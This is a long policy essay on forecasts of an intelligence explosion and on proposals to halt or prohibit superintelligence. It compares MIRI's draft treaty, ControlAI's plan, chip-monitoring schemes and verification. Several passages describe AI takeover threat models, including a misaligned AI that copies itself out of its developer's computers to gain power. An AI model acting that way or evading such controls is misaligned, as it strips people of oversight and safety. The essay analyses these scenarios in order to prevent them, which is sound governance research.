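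METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives the best-known outside measure. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. If the recent trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will complete tasks that take people several months. But METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours with its current tasks, so most of that extrapolation covers a range nobody has measured. Test problems also tend to have a clear goal and quick feedback, while real researchers, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, have to choose what to work on, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for a result.

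AI systems' abilities are uneven compared with those of human experts. They generally beat experts who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complicated debugging. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete in hours or days. In an early demonstration, an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, although workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

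### Whether the loop already sustains itself

A company can automate much of its research without causing an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would now accelerate if a company added no more people or chips. For Chan and colleagues, an explosion requires this kind of self-sustaining acceleration.

The test uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On existing estimates, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If each point makes AI research 15% more productive, 4.5 points roughly double the research effort, which is just enough for the next doubling to take no longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reported productivity that each point has added only about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research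 effort by about half, and progress would slow down without more people or chips. They say the gain per point has been rising lately, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and it is sensitive to its inputs. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples, which amounts to returns of 1. (Effort here includes computing power for experiments, so these returns are not quite the same quantity as Chan and colleagues' r.) They also list an estimate, covering every stage of training, that algorithms improve tenfold a year. Using that estimate would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research effort has probably more than tripled each year lately, given how much more AI OpenAI now runs for its own coding, and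 faster growth in effort would push the threshold back up. "Not yet" is a reasonable best guess, but one better measurement could overturn it.

The measured 9% also describes companies where people still do much of the work, so it does not test Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, which are about what happens once people are no longer part of the loop. Companies keep adding chips, partly with money they earn from better AI, so progress could accelerate before the software loop can sustain itself. However, Cunningham and colleagues expect the loops that run through the wider economy to be slower.

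### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century of technological progress in a decade would hold even if the software feedback loop failed. They start from the point when AI contributes as much research effort as all human researchers combined, and ask how fast total effort grows after that.

Their equation has the same form as Chan and colleagues', but it describes technology as a whole, with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. With these values, 4% more researchers every year produce productivity growth of 1.25% a year, which is roughly the historical pattern. Making progress ten times faster at once requires 21.5 times as much research effort, because parallel researchers duplicate work. Sustaining that pace while ideas get harder to find then requires effort to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, or 29-fold over ten years. Multiplying the 21.5-fold and 29-fold increases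 gives their 600-fold requirement.

In the paper's conservative case, training runs stop growing because there isn't enough electrical power, and AI does not set off a software feedback loop. Algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computing power available for running AI doubles each year. AI research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. (A later passage gives ten-billion-fold for what seems to be the same case, but the smaller number follows from the paper's table.) With that increase, the equation gives more than three hundred years of progress. Ten-million-fold is so far above 600-fold that AI could improve much more slowly than the paper assumes and still supply enough effort.

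The argument depends far more on the assumption that AI thinking can replace human research. Human researchers also run experiments, build prototypes and wait for drug trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by giving cognitive labour a weight of 0.7 and physical labour and equipment a weight of 0.3, based on the share of research spending that goes to labour. The required growth in AI effort then rises to roughly 10,000-fold, still well below ten million. But in this version of the equation, more thinking can always make up for missing experiments, though each one takes more thinking to replace than the last.

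MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a less favorable possibility in a footnote they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. AI researchers might first do the work that can proceed in parallel, leaving work that has to happen one step after another. If progress then grows only with the logarithm of research effort, a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress about 13 times faster, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is no longer clear under this assumption.

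"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that abundant cognitive labour would change how research uses equipment. It would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing the most informative experiment, and simulations could replace some experiments. The paper considers a century's worth of progress in a decade more likely than not. It argues that mathematics, computer science and computational biology could raise the average across fields to that level even if medicine stood still. Averaging in this way makes the forecast easier to meet but also less alarming, since a century of progress in mathematics would not by itself give anyone a new weapon. The calculation makes the forecast plausible for fields that need little besides thinking, but supports it much less for other fields. People would also need time to adopt what researchers invent.

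### What AI researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. They found seven through publications, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so earlier. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement. But technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews. Eleven participants mentioned computing power as a limit and five mentioned data, and the models include the same limits. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having good ideas to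 be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of ideas.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Some participants attributed this split to company researchers having watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Others pointed out that believers are more likely to join these companies, and that companies which depend on investors have reasons to exaggerate. Academics face pressures too. One participant said that raising an intelligence explosion could get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The split is therefore weak evidence about who is right.

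The counts are approximate. One author identified the themes alone, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the participants into categories such as whether they saw a clear path. The interviews also took place months before the rise from 1% to 26% that Anthropic reports, and some participants may have changed their minds since.

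## Whether aligned superintelligence would solve the remaining problems

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject what they call the "all or nothing" view, which many people who expect superintelligence hold. On this view, alignment is the only problem worth working on beforehand. A misaligned superintelligence would take over, making any earlier decisions about space law or the rights of software irrelevant, while an aligned one could be asked to solve those problems and would do so better than people could.

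The argument works only if every superintelligence will either be aligned and solve the remaining problems, or be misaligned and take over. Whether that is true depends on what "aligned" means. A superintelligence that perfectly obeys a dictator is aligned in the usual sense, but it won't solve the problem of dictatorship. If "aligned" instead means acting for everyone's good, an aligned AI might well solve the remaining problems, but the dictator's AI then fits neither case, because it is not aligned and does not take over from the dictator. The argument also assumes that nobody makes an important, irreversible decision before the superintelligence arrives, and that whoever controls it will ask for its help and listen to its advice.

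*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* points out that most people don't care about the welfare of AI systems or wild animals, so an aligned superintelligence might handle such problems better than people would, even if nobody directed it to. This weaker version of the view is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require the superintelligence to be perfect. An answer to it has to show both that superintelligence might leave some problems unsolved and that work done now would improve the outcome.

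### The list of grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse count a development as a grand challenge if decisions about handling it change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. The scale runs from immediate, painless human extinction to a civilization in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome. A technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources can therefore qualify without threatening extinction. The list is so long because the threshold is low, though nobody can measure the value of the future to a tenth of a percent.

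| Grand challenge | Examples | Why start before superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems with their own goals disempower people | It may come before AI can help |
| Highly destructive technologies | New bioweapons, drone swarms, far larger nuclear arsenals | They may come before AI can help |
| Concentrated power | Automated armies loyal to one leader | It may come before AI can help, and chances to prevent it may close |
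| Value lock-in | A regime staffed by permanently loyal AI, treaties nobody can leave | Chances to prevent it may close |
| AI agents and digital minds | Liability for what agents do, welfare and rights for AI | Chances to set good rules may close |
| Space governance | Claims to resources in the Solar System and beyond | Chances to set good rules may close |
| New competitive pressures | Countries that drop precautions to keep up, easier blackmail | Chances to limit them may close |
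| Epistemic disruption | Mass persuasion, or people who ignore good AI advice | It may come before AI can help |
| Abundance | Gains in wealth that reach only a few | Richer societies tend to spend more on safety |
| Unknown unknowns | Discoveries that overturn existing plans | Better decision-making would help with any of them |

Many of the remaining problems are not about how to design AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to the challenges of the Industrial Revolution, most of which were not about steam engines. Measures that address one problem can also make another worse. Merging all AGI development into a single project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would concentrate power. Rights for digital minds might give AI systems less reason to seize power, but might also rule out some methods of aligning them. Someone who works on alignment alone could miss these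 trade-offs.

### When deferring makes sense

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that many problems can wait. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, a chemist who searches for drugs by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives and discovers far more. This limits what extra effort can achieve, but it is no reason to stop all drug research, because patients who fall ill in the meantime would still benefit. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also mostly defer work on nanotechnology and on technology for reshaping human preferences, though they want a few people to become experts in each.

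Aligned superintelligence may arrive too late to solve some problems. A group could seize a country using AI of intermediate ability and would then control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before AI takeover, because AI can seize power more easily with the help of people who already have some power. Similarly, AI that damages public debate may come before AI that can help govern it. Drug discovery can wait, since a molecule that cures a disease in 2026 will still cure it in 2031. People can sometimes postpone other problems. For instance, countries could agree not to send probes beyond the Solar System until they have had AI advice on how to share the resources there.

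Other opportunities disappear with time. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and the last major treaty on outer space has lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. The treaty is limited evidence that early rules would survive an intelligence explosion, because few countries could have gained much by breaking it for most of that time. A more convincing reason to expect early rules to last is that human institutions, including treaty negotiations, move slowly. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years, so many of those in charge during an intelligence explosion will have taken their jobs before it began.

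Early work can also affect how much AI helps and whom it helps. Researchers who collect good data or define questions clearly might get useful AI assistance a few months sooner, which could matter a great deal if progress is fast. In March 2025, when the paper appeared, British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best publicly available models. Governments would need to change their procurement rules and train staff, and some officials would still prefer advice that flatters them. AI companies also have to decide how an adviser should behave. If they tell it to obey both the US Constitution and the President, they need to decide how sure it must be that an order is unconstitutional before refusing it. This need for preparation seems the strongest reason against waiting, because it would remain even if an aligned superintelligence could solve every problem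 on the list.

### Agreements made before anyone knows who will win

Dafoe suggested that people might agree to share the wealth from AI while nobody knows who will own it. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to the United States and China. Each could promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race to superintelligence. They argue that both should want this deal, because a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of having everything.

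The argument that a certain 20% share of resources is worth more than a 20% chance of all of them depends on diminishing returns. Suppose having all the resources is worth 1. If value is proportional to resources, both options are worth 0.2. If value grows with the square root of resources, the certain share is worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45, while the gamble is still worth 0.2.

If each side values a share of the total at its square root, a side whose chance of winning is p will accept any certain share above p². The two sides then have 2p(1−p) of the total to bargain over. If their chances are 80% and 20%, the leader accepts anything above 64% and its rival anything above 4%, which leaves 32%. At even odds 50% is left, and at 99 to 1 only 2%. This supports the claim that the opportunity for a deal closes as the winner becomes clear, but a deal is still possible when one side is already ahead.

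For personal income, the square root is a cautious assumption, because it implies a risk aversion of 0.5, while the US federal guidance on cost-benefit analysis that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite uses 1.4. States competing for power may value their shares differently. A government that fears its rival cares about relative strength, and 20% of the world's military power may be worth little against a rival with 80%. But a deal could also avoid the damage a race might do. Suppose the race has a 10% chance of destroying everything. Even if value is proportional to share, racing is then worth 72% of the total to the leader and 18% to its rival, which leaves 10% for them to bargain over.

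The larger difficulty is trust. Once one side has superintelligence, it would have to keep its promise to share but would have no incentive to do so. The weaker side could gain from a deal that a victorious rival had only a one-in-three chance of honouring, provided that signing did not set it back in the race. But if the deal required it to slow down, it would need a far more reliable promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI might make promises binding, for example through automated armies that verifiably cannot breach a treaty, or independent "treaty bots" that enforce one. They concede that making such commitments credible is very hard. Both sides would have to trust this technology before either had won.

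### Whether later AI labour will swamp early work

Most items on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list meet their conditions. *Which questions can't we punt* proposes a stricter rule for AI strategy research, which is to postpone questions about later stages unless there is a definite reason to study them now. It puts the end of the early period a month or two after humanity's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's level, perhaps in five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. After that, today's work on a question would be a tiny part of the total.

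Under this rule, researchers would mostly postpone questions about how to divide up galaxies, which legal system would suit superintelligent agents, and how to align superintelligence itself. People who hold the all-or-nothing view would defer everything except alignment, but if AI will soon do a hundred times as much research on everything, they need to explain why alignment is different. They can answer that nobody should trust an AI to do alignment research while its own alignment is in doubt. But a similar answer applies to coups, since nobody should expect an AI controlled by the plotters to help prevent one.

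A commenter on the essay argues that the chance of later AI work on a topic should lower its priority without ruling it out. If a topic has a 50% chance of receiving more than 100 times as much work from AI in time, and otherwise receives no appreciable extra work, research on it today keeps about half its value (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.5). If the chance is 90%, it keeps about a tenth. The best project on one topic is often more than twice as good as the best on another, so a 50% chance may not be enough reason to switch. The commenter also considers logarithmic returns, where each doubling of the total work on a topic adds the same value. In that case, researchers should do about half as much work in total on a topic with a 50% chance of receiving this much AI work as on an equally important topic with no such chance, and about a tenth as much if the chance is 90%.

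How much to defer therefore depends largely on how often a 90% estimate is justified. The commenter thinks it rarely is, because outside researchers may lack access to the best AI, new ideas take time to spread, and AI may become good at engineering long before it becomes good at philosophy. One co-author disagrees, replying that people before the Industrial Revolution could safely have predicted that the capacity for thinking about space strategy would grow greatly before anyone reached the Moon. This is true, but about two centuries separated the Industrial Revolution from the Moon landing, and an intelligence explosion would shorten the interval. Another commenter notes that strategy consists almost entirely of thinking, whereas defences against pathogens, for example, also take time to build, a delay that more AI researchers would not remove.

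The stricter rule has the advantage of leaving fewer topics. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a 0.1% threshold to decide what belongs on their list, but it doesn't rank the topics, and their timing conditions exclude few of them. They favour work that would help with many challenges at once, such as improving how governments make decisions. That is sensible when nobody knows which challenge will come first, but it doesn't tell a funder how to divide money between pathogen detection and space law. Multiplying each topic's importance by the chance that AI help comes too late, much as the commenter does, would at least produce a ranking that people could debate.

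### Whether alignment is still the bottleneck

In a forum discussion of MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, Greg Colbourn objected that AI takeover outweighs every other challenge. He put the chance of takeover at about 90% if anyone builds superintelligence, and said nobody had shown that aligning one was possible even in principle. Moorhouse answered that a car crash on the way to a wedding would ruin it, but that this doesn't justify spending almost the whole wedding budget on car safety. Colbourn replied that car crashes are unlikely. He compared the situation instead to a wedding where one of the couple is about to join a Mars mission that half the engineers among the guests consider a death trap.

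Moorhouse also compared two people who put the chance of takeover at 60% and 1%. If all kinds of work are equally tractable and neglected, the first person should think work against takeover is 60 times as important as the second does. Other work matters only if no takeover happens, so the first person should value it 40/99, or about 0.4 times, as much as the second. They therefore disagree far less about the importance of other work than about the importance of preventing takeover. With Colbourn's estimate of 90%, the figure is 10/99, or about 0.1, which is a large discount but leaves some value. Colbourn also makes a stronger claim, that only a global moratorium can prevent takeover, and he thinks this would make nearly all the other work redundant. But even under a moratorium, governments would still have disputes over drones and surveillance systems.

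Estimates of the risk vary widely. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half gave at least a 10% chance that loss of control over AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which defends a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, quotes MacAskill calling the risk high but not extreme, "e.g. 1%-40%". MacAskill wants an "everything and the kitchen sink" response that includes slowing the intelligence explosion. Under Moorhouse's simplifying assumptions, other work would be somewhat more valuable than work against takeover even if the risk were 40%.

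MIRI's researchers expect any superintelligence built soon to be misaligned by default. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that there are reasonable arguments for expecting AI takeover without a concerted effort to prevent it, so the two sides differ mainly over what such an effort could achieve in the time available. Colbourn thinks superintelligence would need at least "13 9s" of safety, a failure rate of one in ten trillion. Sharmake, another participant in the discussion, thinks closer to one or two nines might be enough, a failure rate of 10% to 1%.

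*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* also considers a middle course: building human-level AI, using it to work on the world's major problems, and holding off on superintelligence. This would work only if AI stayed near human level long enough to be useful. *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, gives reasons to doubt that it would. AI could modify itself much faster and more fundamentally than people can, and human brains are far from the limits of intelligence, partly because the width of the birth canal restricted their growth. These points suggest that AI could far exceed human ability, but they don't establish how quickly it would do so.

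MIRI agrees with the all-or-nothing view that a misaligned superintelligence would make other problems irrelevant. But it prioritizes a Halt because it doubts that anyone can solve alignment in time.

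## Plans to halt or prohibit superintelligence and the research they need

Some people who doubt that developers can align a superintelligence in time propose delaying its development. The worldwide Halt that MIRI proposes might last for decades, and ControlAI asks for at least 20 years without superintelligence. Neither plan could begin immediately, even if every government wanted it, because nobody knows where all the AI chips are, how inspectors could reliably tell what the chips are computing, or how quickly a state that broke the agreement could build dangerous AI. Much of the work on a halt is therefore research into questions like these.

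### MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions under their four scenarios. Besides Off Switch and Halt, there is a US National Project, in which the American government races to superintelligence in order to control AI development everywhere. Light-Touch means that companies carry on with little interference, and Threat of Sabotage means that states hold one another back by threatening to wreck AI projects. Barnett and Scher rate the danger in each case:

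| Scenario | AI takes control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they follow mainly from how each scenario is described. The first row seems to describe a halt that countries have already agreed to and can enforce. Barnett and Scher address the chance of getting that far only in a separate list of drawbacks, where they call the halt "difficult to implement". A government deciding where to put its effort would want to know that chance and what happens if negotiations fail halfway. Barnett and Scher say they weighed how likely each scenario is against how far working on it would reduce the risk, but they give no figures.

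Advocates of a halt accept that there is no political will for one at present, so they ask first for the ability to halt. A state that doesn't expect extinction could still want this "Off Switch", because the same monitoring would help against terrorists and other dangerous uses of AI. MIRI's *Summary*, published in April 2026, notes that building the infrastructure could take years, and that controls on chips will become much less promising if the supply chain expands first. This is a good argument for starting early on measures that are cheap to maintain but slow to set up, such as a register of large chip clusters. It is a weaker argument for permanent inspections inside data centres, which would cost companies money and expose their secrets from the first day, even if no halt ever followed.

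Barnett and Scher admit that Off Switch plans lack a concrete goal, and they want someone to work out a detailed design. They ask whether the US president could halt AI development tomorrow, and under which legal powers. They also ask what the smallest useful version of the switch would be, perhaps one that works only inside the United States, and how many false alarms are acceptable if pressing it too late means losing everything. They think the hardest part will be persuading decision makers to build it.

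### From emergency to moratorium

The agenda divides a halt into three stages, and only the first, acute risk mitigation, assumes an emergency. In that stage, governments respond to a threat such as a misaligned AI that has copied itself out of its developer's computers and is trying to gain power. Barnett and Scher ask how the world would shut such a system down, a problem they compare to fighting a computer worm. They also ask which incidents would convince which decision makers, since evidence that alarms one person often doesn't alarm another, and how to make sure that governments afterwards address the whole problem instead of only fixing the particular fault. Countries could skip this stage by halting before anything goes wrong, and MIRI warns that a disaster may come without a smaller one first.

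A short-term pause would last months to years. It could start in the United States alone or everywhere at once, and the choice depends on how far ahead American companies are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. Six months is enough to open negotiations but probably not to build a system of inspections, so most of that system would have to exist already. The agenda therefore includes finding out where the chips are and how many of them governments could not quickly locate. It also includes estimating breakout time, the time a country would need to do something prohibited once it started trying. One question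 is how long China or North Korea would take to produce a chip in the class of Nvidia's H100, given various starting conditions in their chip industries.

The long-term moratorium could last years, decades or even centuries. Research questions for this stage include which AI systems people could safely keep developing, how the agreement could survive changes of government better than the Iran nuclear deal did, and whether countries should lengthen breakout time by dismantling the chip supply chain. Barnett and Scher leave most of these questions for later, when a pause would have brought more people and political will to the subject. They make an exception for choices during the short pause that could make a longer one harder, such as letting chips or dangerous knowledge spread.

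### ControlAI's twenty years

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Andrea Miotti, who directs ControlAI, proposed banning AI systems developed with more than an agreed amount of computing power and beginning negotiations on an international agency to enforce the ban. ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, covers much more and has three phases.

Phase 0, called Safety, prevents superintelligence for at least 20 years. It bans AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape their environment, requires models to have predictable limits, and makes developers get a licence for models above a certain size. National regulators, independent of political decision-making, would enforce these rules under an international treaty. They could stop training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.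 Phase 1, Stability, sets up an international oversight system that can withstand competition between states and deal with rogue developers. Phase 2, Flourishing, develops transformative AI as a tool under human control, still without superintelligence.

In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti calls ControlAI's figure of 20 years a "forcing function". It does not come from an estimate of how hard alignment is. Planners given a definite number have to check whether their measures would hold for that long, whereas a vague goal would let them settle for measures that help a little. He adds that governments need years to build institutions. ControlAI expects superintelligence within three to 15 years if nobody intervenes, so a 20-year ban would have to outlast even the longest of those forecasts. If alignment turned out to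 need 40 years, the countries involved would have to renew the ban.

Each phase needs knowledge that nobody has yet. A regulator that must reject unpredictable models has to know what a model will be able to do before anyone trains it. Miotti says scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used in training, show that a larger model will be more powerful but not when it will reach a given level at coding or persuasion. He compares this to physics before anyone could measure temperature. Phase 1 needs ways to verify compliance and to make staying in the treaty worthwhile. Phase 2 needs a mature science of intelligence because its tools are supposed to be powerful yet stay within known limits.

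The ban on AI improving AI targets an intelligence explosion most directly. It would stop the software feedback loop without anyone having to set a limit on computing power. It is also very broad, because it covers systems found by mathematical optimisation, which include practically every current language model. In 2024 it would mostly have prohibited something companies hoped to do. Anthropic says AI now writes most of the company's code, so the ban would now force companies to give up their normal way of working.

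### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues, including Barnett, published a draft treaty six months after the agenda. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit both training and research. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Smaller runs would need neither. The ban would prevent anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

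Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or equivalent chips, outside a monitored facility. Intelligence and police agencies would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections, and the coalition would track every new chip from the factory. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access, because nobody has yet developed a tamper-resistant on-chip mechanism to replace them.

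The draft's most unusual part is its limits on research. It would forbid work that advances general AI capabilities or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for specific applications such as self-driving cars. Verification would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The core group may be smaller still. *Article IX*, part of a related draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*, cites an estimate by David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, that there are fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of computing power to develop a frontier model. Monitoring human experts will no longer be enough if AI systems learn to do this research themselves.

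The opening article of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, forbids states to develop superintelligence "by any means", which would cover methods that need few chips, or none of the present kind. ControlAI's bans also cover more than chips, but they are defined by dangerous properties that an inspector would have to recognise in a model. MIRI's thresholds, such as 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, are easier to check but less informative about danger, because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because a limit set too high could be fatal.

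### How better algorithms weaken chip controls

MIRI's draft restricts research because MIRI assumes both that alignment is hard, so a halt may have to last for decades, and that algorithms improve quickly. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. Over a two-year pause it would fall ninefold, and monitoring large data centres might still be enough, but over ten years it would fall about 59,000-fold.

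Progress at the estimated rate would weaken the 16-chip limit. An H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second during training, so 16 of them would need about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. After three years of progress, the same chips could match the result of such a run in about four weeks. After ten years, they would need less than 20 minutes, and a single chip would need less than five hours. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider wrong.

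Progress would probably be slower than this during a halt, because the estimate comes from years in which developers had more chips every year and shared many of their ideas. Chan and colleagues expect lower returns when the stock of chips stops growing, and Barnett and Scher note that ideas may get harder to find and that people working in secret would have fewer resources. But even if efficiency grew by only 50% a year, it would improve 58-fold in ten years, and the 16 chips could do the two-year run in about 12 days. A sudden advance could also undermine the arrangement with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the training compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of normal progress.

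An intelligence explosion would make all this worse. If three years of progress happened in one, the pace Davidson thought most likely, the training requirement would fall 27-fold in the first year. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop before anyone has an AI that can automate AI research. Once such a system exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which takes more intrusive monitoring. Most of the questions about locating chips and shutting down rogue systems would matter even if AI progressed slowly, but a fast takeoff means they need to be answered before AI can automate AI research.

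Other plans set their limits much higher. Appendix B of *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, gives an example that caps training at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and running a model at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The US government would begin by asking companies to stop larger runs, while warning other countries that it might resume if they did not follow. If training became three times as efficient each year, then in a little over six years a model trained at MIRI's limit would match one trained at Aguirre's today. This suggests that whether research continues may matter more than where the training cap is first set.

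### Verification and defection

Large chip clusters are among the best targets for inspectors because they are expensive, use a lot of electricity and get their chips from few suppliers. But Barnett and Scher concede that the same buildings serve harmless purposes, that some chips may sit in military facilities, and that it may be hard to tell dangerous work from ordinary use. Secret research doesn't need a large building. The plans therefore look most effective against a new giant data centre and least effective against a small team with a good idea, a threat that grows as algorithms improve.

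The two plans also rely on different parties to enforce the rules. *A Narrow Path* needs independent national regulators, but China's regulators operate under the Communist Party, and local officials may have reasons to protect a company. During China's air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent in its own inspectors. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would each verify compliance by their own means, so the plan does not depend on regulators being independent. China already admits international inspectors to its civil nuclear sites, so it could conceivably accept outside checks on AI data centres, though these would reveal more about commercial and military plans.

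A state might also comply at first and leave once it no longer needs the other parties. China, for example, will have less to fear from chip export controls once it can make advanced chips in large numbers. Under the treaty Scher and colleagues propose, members would respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and would disrupt the offending project if necessary. They acknowledge that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk that someone is secretly building superintelligence and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build it themselves. Because their draft lets chips remain in use, a country that abandoned the treaty might need little time to build superintelligence. Dismantling the chip industry could lengthen that time to a decade or more, but they judge it too costly to be politically viable.

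Leaders' temptation to break an agreement depends on what they believe about alignment. In an appendix on points of disagreement, Barnett and Scher assume that nobody wins a race to superintelligence, because a misaligned one would kill everyone, no matter who built it. A government that shares this belief gains nothing by cheating, so an agreement among such governments would largely enforce itself. But if a government thinks its own scientists have a good chance of aligning a superintelligence, it has a strong reason to cheat, especially if everyone else has stopped. Research that persuades only one side of the danger could therefore make that side easier to exploit. This makes the agenda's question about how to build a common understanding of the risks more important than it seems next to the technical questions.

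The appendix lists other assumptions that would change the plan if they were wrong. If defensive technology could usually keep up with AI-assisted attacks, letting many actors have powerful AI would be less dangerous. Barnett and Scher doubt that it could, particularly for biological weapons. If alignment were easy, a national project would avoid its worst risk but could still provoke a war. Barnett and Scher also assume that AI goes from roughly human level to superhuman in less than a decade. Slower progress would leave more time to learn from accidents and might make a later halt sufficient.

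### Abuse and delay

An authority that can stop AI everywhere has to know where the chips are and what leading researchers are doing. A government could use that knowledge against its opponents, or stop its rivals' AI while secretly continuing its own. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of lock-in under a halt as medium, and they ask how to protect the Off Switch from illegitimate use. Miotti answers on the podcast that people already accept not being allowed to build a nuclear weapon in their backyard. The comparison supports some international control, but far more people use AI at work than use enriched uranium.

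Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny than their treaty is, because if a private company builds an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people will control it. Under their proposal, shared control, narrow legal authority and transparency would limit the treaty's new powers. The comparison is convincing to readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who expect it in 50 years will compare the treaty with ordinary regulation and find the surveillance excessive for such a remote threat.

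A halt also delays whatever good superintelligence would do. How long a delay is worth accepting depends on the size of the risk and on whose lives count. A 10% chance of extinction, the figure Scher and colleagues use, means about 800 million expected deaths among people now alive. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If superintelligence would immediately prevent all 60 million deaths each year, someone who cares only about people now alive should accept a delay of up to 13 years to remove the risk entirely. If it would prevent half of them, the limit is 27 years. If it would prevent all of them but the risk is 1%, the limit is 16 months. Justifying a halt that lasts decades therefore requires a high estimate of the risk, a modest estimate of superintelligence's benefits, or, as in Bostrom's argument about delay, concern for people not yet born.

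Scher and colleagues would reduce their plan's downsides by allowing current models and narrow AI for fields such as medicine. They concede that the plan would hurt industry and financial markets and give up the American lead in AI.

### How a halt would end

MIRI's draft treaty sets no date for lifting its restrictions. Possible conditions for doing so include a record of alignment researchers solving problems in their field for years, wide agreement that their methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. The first two seem hard to meet, because Scher and colleagues themselves expect the toughest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, which the treaty forbids anyone to build. A long record of success with weaker models would be limited evidence about those problems. Research questions on the agenda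 include under what conditions a highly secure AGI project might continue as an exception, and whether people could first make themselves more intelligent, for instance through biological enhancement or by emulating brains in software.

Some proposals avoid an open-ended halt. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, presented in the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, would start a pause only when government AI safety institutes find the risks unacceptable. Such a treaty may be easier to sign because nobody gives anything up at first. Scher and colleagues object to waiting because no one can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Chip stocks would also keep growing in the meantime, and governments might build secret facilities. Their objection is strongest if progress is fast, because the institutes would have to test a model, agree on the result and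 persuade governments to act before the next one arrived.

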